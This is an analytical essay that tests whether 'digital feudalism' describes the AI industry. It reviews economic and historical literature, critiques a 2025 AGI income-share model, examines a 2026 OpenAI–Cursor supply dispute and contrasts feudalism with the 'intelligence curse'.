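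Even a sole ruler would face a conflict between his present and future wishes. If he changes his mind at 80 about what he wanted at 50, the AI must either follow the new order or refuse it. If it follows new orders, his goals can drift, and anyone who can influence or imitate him can redirect the whole system. If it refuses, his original goals are secure, but he no longer rules. A person who wants power for its own sake would hesitate to build a system that could overrule him. He might therefore put off the final step until he was close to death, and his rivals would know that he had this reason to delay.

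## Digital feudalism as a description

Some critics of technology companies use the phrase *digital feudalism* to claim that the owners of essential digital systems relate to their users as medieval European lords related to vassals and serfs. A vassal was usually a free man, often an armed landholder, who swore loyalty to a lord in return for protection and land. A serf was a peasant who had to work for the lord and could not lawfully leave the estate. People who use the phrase don't always say which they mean. The difference is important because serfs were usually born into their position instead of agreeing to it as vassals did.

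### From the open internet to technofeudalism

In *Digital Feudalism*, Meinrath, Losey and Pickard (2011) applied the phrase to the internet. They described the internet as a vast commons that taxpayers had originally funded, that no single organisation could own or control, and where users could choose their own devices and run whatever programs they liked. They feared that structural changes, which they called "enclosures" after the fencing-off of common land, would end this. Historians usually connect enclosure with the rise of capitalist farming, so the comparison with feudalism was loose from the start.

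In *When It Comes to Security, We're Back to Feudalism*, Schneier (2012) gave the feudal comparison a more exact meaning. He argued that people who kept their email, documents and phones with Google or Apple had in effect pledged allegiance to that company, because they trusted it to protect things they could no longer protect themselves. He called the companies lords and the users their vassals, though he acknowledged that people can refuse one lord or divide their allegiance among several. In *Feudal Security* (2012), he complained that the modern arrangement is "ad hoc and one-sided". He wanted legal limits on what companies could do with people's data, a right to have it deleted, and liability for companies that mishandled it.

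Economists then turned from security to income. Mariana Mazzucato argued in *Preventing Digital Feudalism* (2019) that large platforms collect rents from their users' data using technology that governments had paid to develop. Cédric Durand's book *Technoféodalisme* (2020) compared platforms to the land that peasants worked. Users and firms stay because they would lose the data, contacts and customers they have built up there if they left, and Durand thinks the owners increasingly gain by capturing value that others produce. The American Vandal's *The Technofeudal Text* credits him with coining the word "technofeudalism". But Geddes used it the same year in *Meet Your New Overlords* (2020), a law journal article largely about platforms that wrongly suppress what their users post.

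Yanis Varoufakis, a former Greek finance minister, went furthest, claiming in *Technofeudalism* (2023) that capitalism is already over. He argued that platforms have replaced markets, because a platform's owner decides which buyers meet which sellers, and that "cloud rent" has replaced profit. He called people who post and review for free "cloud serfs", and described firms that can reach customers only through Amazon as vassals who hand over a large part of each sale.

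Schneier was describing a relationship between a company and its customers, while Varoufakis is describing a whole economic system. Evidence for Schneier's claim is easy to find, but it does little to establish Varoufakis's much broader one.

### How the phrase reached AI

Wright, a former technology executive, applied the phrase to AI in *Artificial Intelligence Threatens to Increase Knowledge Inequality*, an essay from about 2023 for the magazine Inkstick. He argued that AI needs ever more data, computing power and talent, which favours companies that are already rich. He expected everyone else to face "digital serfdom" unless governments acted, and proposed an "AI Inclusion Index" to track who had access to data, tools and computing power.

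Wright was right that large models are expensive to train. He cited a forecast that the cost of training one would rise from $100 million to $500 million by 2030, and Anthropic already spends billions on computing. But a high cost of entry only explains why an industry has few companies, as in airliner manufacturing. It doesn't show that the industry's customers are in the position of serfs.

According to Pesce's *Notes on Digital Feudalism*, Emad Mostaque, who founded the AI company Stability AI, imagines in his book *The Last Economy* about five AI companies holding most power and capital while everyone else lives on a basic income. Pesce puts "everyone else" at 90% to 95% of the population, roughly the share of peasants in a feudal economy. He finds the prospect oppressive but not wholly bad, because machine-made goods would be cheap and people who no longer had to earn a living could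 make art or care for others.

### What the 2025 model calculates

Stiefenhofer (2025), in *Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI*, offers a mathematical version. The model has four inputs: human labour L, AGI labour L_A, human-owned capital K and AGI capital K_A. AGI labour does jobs that people used to do, and AGI capital manages investment and production by itself. Each input earns what its last unit adds to output. Stiefenhofer then defines a "power shift" index S:

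S = (income of AGI labour + income of AGI capital) / total income

He works out S for several production functions. In the most useful one,

S = (δ₂L_A^ρ + δ₄K_A^ρ) / (δ₁L^ρ + δ₂L_A^ρ + δ₃K^ρ + δ₄K_A^ρ)

where the δs are the weights of the four inputs and ρ, like σ in "Control over economic production", measures how easily one input can replace another. At ρ = 1 they are perfect substitutes, and when ρ is well below zero each is of little use without the others. Suppose all the weights and quantities start out equal, so that S is 50%, and both AGI inputs then grow a hundredfold:

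| ρ | S afterwards | Human wages compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | Unchanged |
| 0.5 | 91% | 5.5 times |
| 0 | 50% | 10 times |
| −1 | 1% | 3.9 times |

The index depends almost entirely on ρ, which nobody can measure for a technology that doesn't exist yet. Human wages don't fall in any row. Stiefenhofer does predict falling wages, but that result comes from a further assumption that the weights on human inputs shrink as AGI improves.

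The paper also has technical problems. It presents the ρ = 0 case as an example of AGI gradually taking economic power from people, but in that case S depends only on the weights, so it stays the same however much AGI there is. The paper then rescales S by subtracting its minimum and dividing by the gap between its maximum and minimum. This gap is zero when ρ = 0, so the rescaled index is undefined. The paper also describes inputs as strict complements when ρ approaches zero, which is true only when ρ approaches minus infinity.

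A larger difficulty is that S measures AGI's total share of income, not how that income is divided among AGI's owners. If S is 90% and one company owns all the AGI, that company receives 90% of all income. If a thousand companies own equal parts, each receives 0.09%. If everyone on Earth owns an equal share, nobody becomes a lord. Stiefenhofer warns that wealth would flow to a small elite if ownership is concentrated, so he assumes the concentration that a theory of techno-feudalism would have to explain. In places he also treats AGI itself as an owner, but if AI systems owned the capital, their developer would have lost control of it.

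The model supports the claim that if AGI can replace people easily and becomes abundant, most income will go to whoever owns it, but its equations contain no equivalent of a lord's court, an oath or a ban on leaving. Stiefenhofer's remedies, which include an AI dividend for everyone and progressive taxes, make sense as a response to that concentration of income, whether or not it counts as feudalism.

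### What historians mean by feudalism

Historians have used the word "feudalism" in at least three ways. François-Louis Ganshof's *Feudalism* (1944) is the classic narrow account, in which feudalism is a set of obligations between free men of the warrior class and hardly involves peasants. The vassal owes obedience and service, mainly military, and the lord owes protection and upkeep, usually in the form of land called a fief.

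Marc Bloch's *Feudal Society* (1939–40) describes a whole society, whose features include a subject peasantry, payment for service in land instead of salaries, a ruling class of specialist warriors, and authority divided among many holders. Marxist historians emphasize how lords made their living. Peasants had their own plots and tools and could have fed themselves, so lords had to use force or legal privilege to take a share of what the peasants produced.

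Nobody in the Middle Ages thought of themselves as living under feudalism, and many medievalists would prefer to drop the word. Elizabeth Brown argued in *The Tyranny of a Construct* (1974) that it forces very different places and centuries into one pattern. In *Fiefs and Vassals* (1994), Susan Reynolds concluded from the evidence that the standard picture of fiefs comes more from later lawyers than from the early Middle Ages.

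A writer who calls AI feudal could therefore mean a bargain between powerful parties, the break-up of public authority, or the exploitation of peasants. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others.

### Feature by feature

A vassal held land from a lord in return for service, by custom often forty days of fighting a year, while a customer of an AI company owes only money. But neither fully owns what they depend on. Frontiers of Socio-Legal Studies describes an argument by Aaron Perzanowski and Jason Schultz that companies are replacing ownership with licences, and that software which needs the company's servers is "tethered property". A closed AI model fits this description because it runs only on computers that the developer or its partners control, unlike an open-weight model running on the customer's own machine.

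**Private jurisdiction.** Many feudal lords held courts for their tenants and kept the fines. An AI developer has a minor form of this power, since it writes its own terms of service, decides who has broken them and closes accounts. Customers can still sue in a public court, and regulators can overrule the developer. The resemblance would be much closer if public courts came to rely on a system that only its developer understood.

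Schneier's original point, that companies offer protection in exchange for loyalty, fits AI well, particularly the restricted cyber tools that developers lend to defenders they have chosen. But medieval obligations ran in both directions, and a vassal whose lord failed him could, at least in theory, renounce his oath. Modern customers owe no loyalty, so a bank can buy protection from two competing developers at once.

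**People bound to the land.** The law tied a serf to the estate, and his lord could send men to bring him back if he left. An AI customer stays because leaving would be expensive. A rival developer can offset that expense with a large enough discount, but a better offer from a neighbouring lord did not legally free a serf.

**Rent instead of profit**

Lords took labour, crops or money as a right, whereas AI developers have to persuade people to buy. The closest medieval parallel is probably the mill. Many lords built one and made their tenants pay to grind their grain there. The lord had invested money and provided a useful service, but the arrangement was feudal because the tenants could not take their grain elsewhere. AI would resemble this if a government made all its agencies use one developer's model, or if no other model could do the work. At present, rival models limit what any developer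 can charge.

### OpenAI and Cursor

In August 2026, SpaceX's purchase of Cursor set off a dispute that looked quite feudal. Cursor, a popular tool for writing software with AI, offered its users models from several developers, including OpenAI. SpaceX completed the $60 billion purchase on 14 August. SpaceX owns xAI, which competes with OpenAI, and SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, had recently lost a lawsuit against OpenAI.

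Two weeks later OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November and would not provide any future ones, including Astra. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* gives distrust as the reason. OpenAI accused Twitter, now part of SpaceX, of breaking a contract after Musk's takeover, and said Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. According to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026), Musk admitted that xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its own models.

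Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, said his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* also reports his estimate that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic.

On 12 November, the planned cutoff date, OpenAI instead extended Cursor's access without setting a new end date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. The two companies announced a new agreement on 2 December. Cursor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra (Constantin, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, 2026). OpenAI says the deal contains stronger protections over how SpaceX may use its models and their outputs. Neither company disclosed the financial terms (The Standard, *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned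 Grok Build access to its models*, 2026).

Three things about the case resemble feudalism. OpenAI threatened to cut off a customer because of its new owner, not because the customer had failed to pay. OpenAI judged for itself that Musk's companies could not be trusted. And the developers who used Cursor had no say when it changed owners, rather like tenants when a manor changed hands.

The tenants could leave, however. Developers could switch to another coding tool, or keep using OpenAI's models inside Cursor by paying OpenAI directly. Cursor had other suppliers, including Anthropic, which promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor. Cursor had also built its own coding model, Composer 2, on an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, as UA.News' *Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models* reports. OpenAI's threat also followed a contract, which gave it a limited time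 to cancel after a change of owner. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract allowed, 76 days.

The 5% figure probably understates what Cursor stood to lose, because some users might have left if they couldn't get the newest OpenAI models. Still, a supplier with such a small share of the traffic has little power to dictate terms. We don't know why OpenAI changed its mind. Clubic relays guesses by the news site TechCrunch that OpenAI wanted the revenue before going public, and that SpaceX wants OpenAI as a customer for its data centres. Anthropic reportedly already pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power. If so, the supposed feudal lords also rent computing power from one another.

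The outcome looks like a commercial dispute between companies that needed each other. If OpenAI's model had been the only one good enough to write software, Cursor would have had to accept almost any terms or close. Political decisions could also push customers toward this kind of dependence. UA.News reports that Cursor told congressional committees it would look into phasing out Chinese open-weight models, and that the committees found no American open model with the price and performance that buyers want. Companies that give up the Chinese models for good security reasons may end up more dependent on two or three American developers.

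### Is it just capitalism?

Evgeny Morozov, a writer on technology and politics, made the best-known case against the phrase in *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason* (2022). He argued that technology companies behave as capitalists do: they spend heavily on research and equipment, produce things that people pay for, and compete for customers. In his view, capitalists have always used force and state favours alongside ordinary trade, so critics who see feudalism wherever a company has political power or takes something without paying are comparing that company with an idealised capitalism.

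The AI industry fits Morozov's description better than Varoufakis's. Anthropic has promised to spend many times its yearly revenue on computing, and it could lose a lot of money if a rival's models are better. Medieval lords could also ruin themselves, but more often through war than through bad investments.

A company may invest to make a better product or to make leaving harder, and much spending does both. Investment alone therefore doesn't show whether a company is capitalist or feudal, as the lord's mill illustrates. A more useful test is what happens when a good competitor appears. If the company has to improve its product or cut its price, it is acting like an ordinary capitalist firm. If its customers can't leave no matter what the competitor offers, its power is closer to a lord's. By this test today's AI developers are plainly capitalist, and anyone who expects AGI to change that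 has to explain why competition would stop.

### One lord who needs no peasants

Feudalism is a poor name for what is claimed about the first developer of AGI. Most accounts of feudal society describe power scattered among many lords, whom kings often struggled to control, while the claim is that a single developer could end up above everyone else. Strong central states did much to end the private armies and courts of medieval lords, so a developer that controlled information, research, production and security standards would resemble a ruler who ended feudalism. Mostaque's five companies fit the term "digital feudalism" much better, but they don't match the claim about one winner.

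The other mismatch concerns labour. Lords were powerful, but they needed peasants to bring in the harvest. After the Black Death killed between a third and a half of England's people in 1348 and 1349, the surviving workers could demand more. Parliament passed a law in 1351 to hold wages down, but wages rose over the following decades. By 1500 serfdom had almost disappeared from England. Scarcity did not free peasants everywhere, and lords in parts of eastern Europe later tightened their hold, but lords in both east and west wanted their peasants to stay.

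An owner of AGI and capable robots might not care whether anyone stays. Serfs supported their lords with their labour, but in Mostaque's scenario people would live on a basic income paid from above. They could not strike and could withhold only their votes, if they still had them, so calling them serfs would overstate their bargaining power.

### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine propose a different comparison in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They start from the *resource curse*, the observation that many countries rich in oil or minerals have bad governments and poor populations. A state funded by taxes on its people's work has a reason to educate them and keep them healthy, while a state funded by oil needs little from most of its citizens except that they don't rebel. Drago and Laine expect AGI to have a similar effect on governments and companies, because once AI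 brings in the income, the people in charge gain less by investing in everyone else.

Suppose a government spends $100,000 on a child's education and expects an extra $150,000 in tax over the child's working life. A government that cares only about revenue will pay for the school. If AI reduces the extra tax to $40,000, the same government loses $60,000 on every child it educates. A democratic government may keep the school open because parents vote, so the school's future depends heavily on how much power voters keep.

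This is much like the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, and Norway's example counts against both. The wider evidence on oil is also disputed. The political scientist Michael Ross found that oil wealth has helped dictators stay in power, especially since the late 1970s. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) compared countries with their own past instead of with one another and found no general tendency for oil to cause dictatorship.

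AI income differs from oil income in ways that could weaken or strengthen the resource curse. Oil money usually reaches the government first, because the state owns the oil or taxes it at the well, whereas AI money reaches companies first and a government gets a share only if it can tax them. An oil state can also prosper while its own people stay poor, because it sells to foreigners. AI companies sell mostly to businesses that in turn sell to the public, and many of those businesses would lose their customers if people everywhere lost their incomes. Owners of AI might still do well by trading chips, energy and machines with one another, but no oil state has ever had to build such an economy. The curse could be stronger with AGI because oil states still need people to serve as soldiers and police, and AGI might remove that need.

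Drago and Laine recommend technical protections against AI catastrophes, so that fear of such catastrophes does not justify central control. They also want to spread AI widely so that ordinary people remain economically useful, and to strengthen democratic institutions before people lose their bargaining power.

### What would tell the two apart

Digital feudalism and the intelligence curse both predict great inequality, so a rise in inequality isn't evidence for one over the other. They differ on whether the powerful still want something from everyone else.

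| | Digital feudalism | Intelligence curse |
|---|---|---|
| What owners want from most people | Fees, data or work | Very little |
| When someone tries to leave | Owners make it costly | Owners don't mind |
| Education and health | Owners and states pay for what keeps people productive | Spending falls unless voters insist on it |
| Who makes the rules | Many private owners, each for their own users | Whoever receives the AI income, including governments |
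| What helps most | Rights to switch, and rules that make systems compatible | Shared ownership, taxes and strong democratic institutions |

One of the earliest signs of which description is right would be how developers treat small customers. If it is feudalism, developers will work hard to attract customers and then make leaving difficult, with long contracts, high charges for moving data and formats that no rival's system can read. If it is the intelligence curse, they will eventually turn paying customers away, because they will earn more by using their chips for their own research or to run their own factories. At present they compete for users with discounts and free access. This counts against the curse having begun, but ordinary capitalists would do the same.

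Public spending would be another sign, but harder to interpret. School budgets could fall because AI tutors teach well at low cost, or because there are fewer children. Better evidence would be whether children in countries with large AI revenues still learned to read and whether poor families there could still see a doctor. The comparison would also have to separate democracies from dictatorships, since Drago and Laine's argument implies a much larger decline where people can't vote.

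Both descriptions could be accurate at different times. A developer that still needs customers' money has good reason to make leaving difficult. Once its AI can earn more without them, it may no longer want them, and firms that reorganised everything around its model would then be in serious trouble. A legal right to switch suppliers would protect customers in the first period but would help much less in the second, when the remaining suppliers might not want them either.
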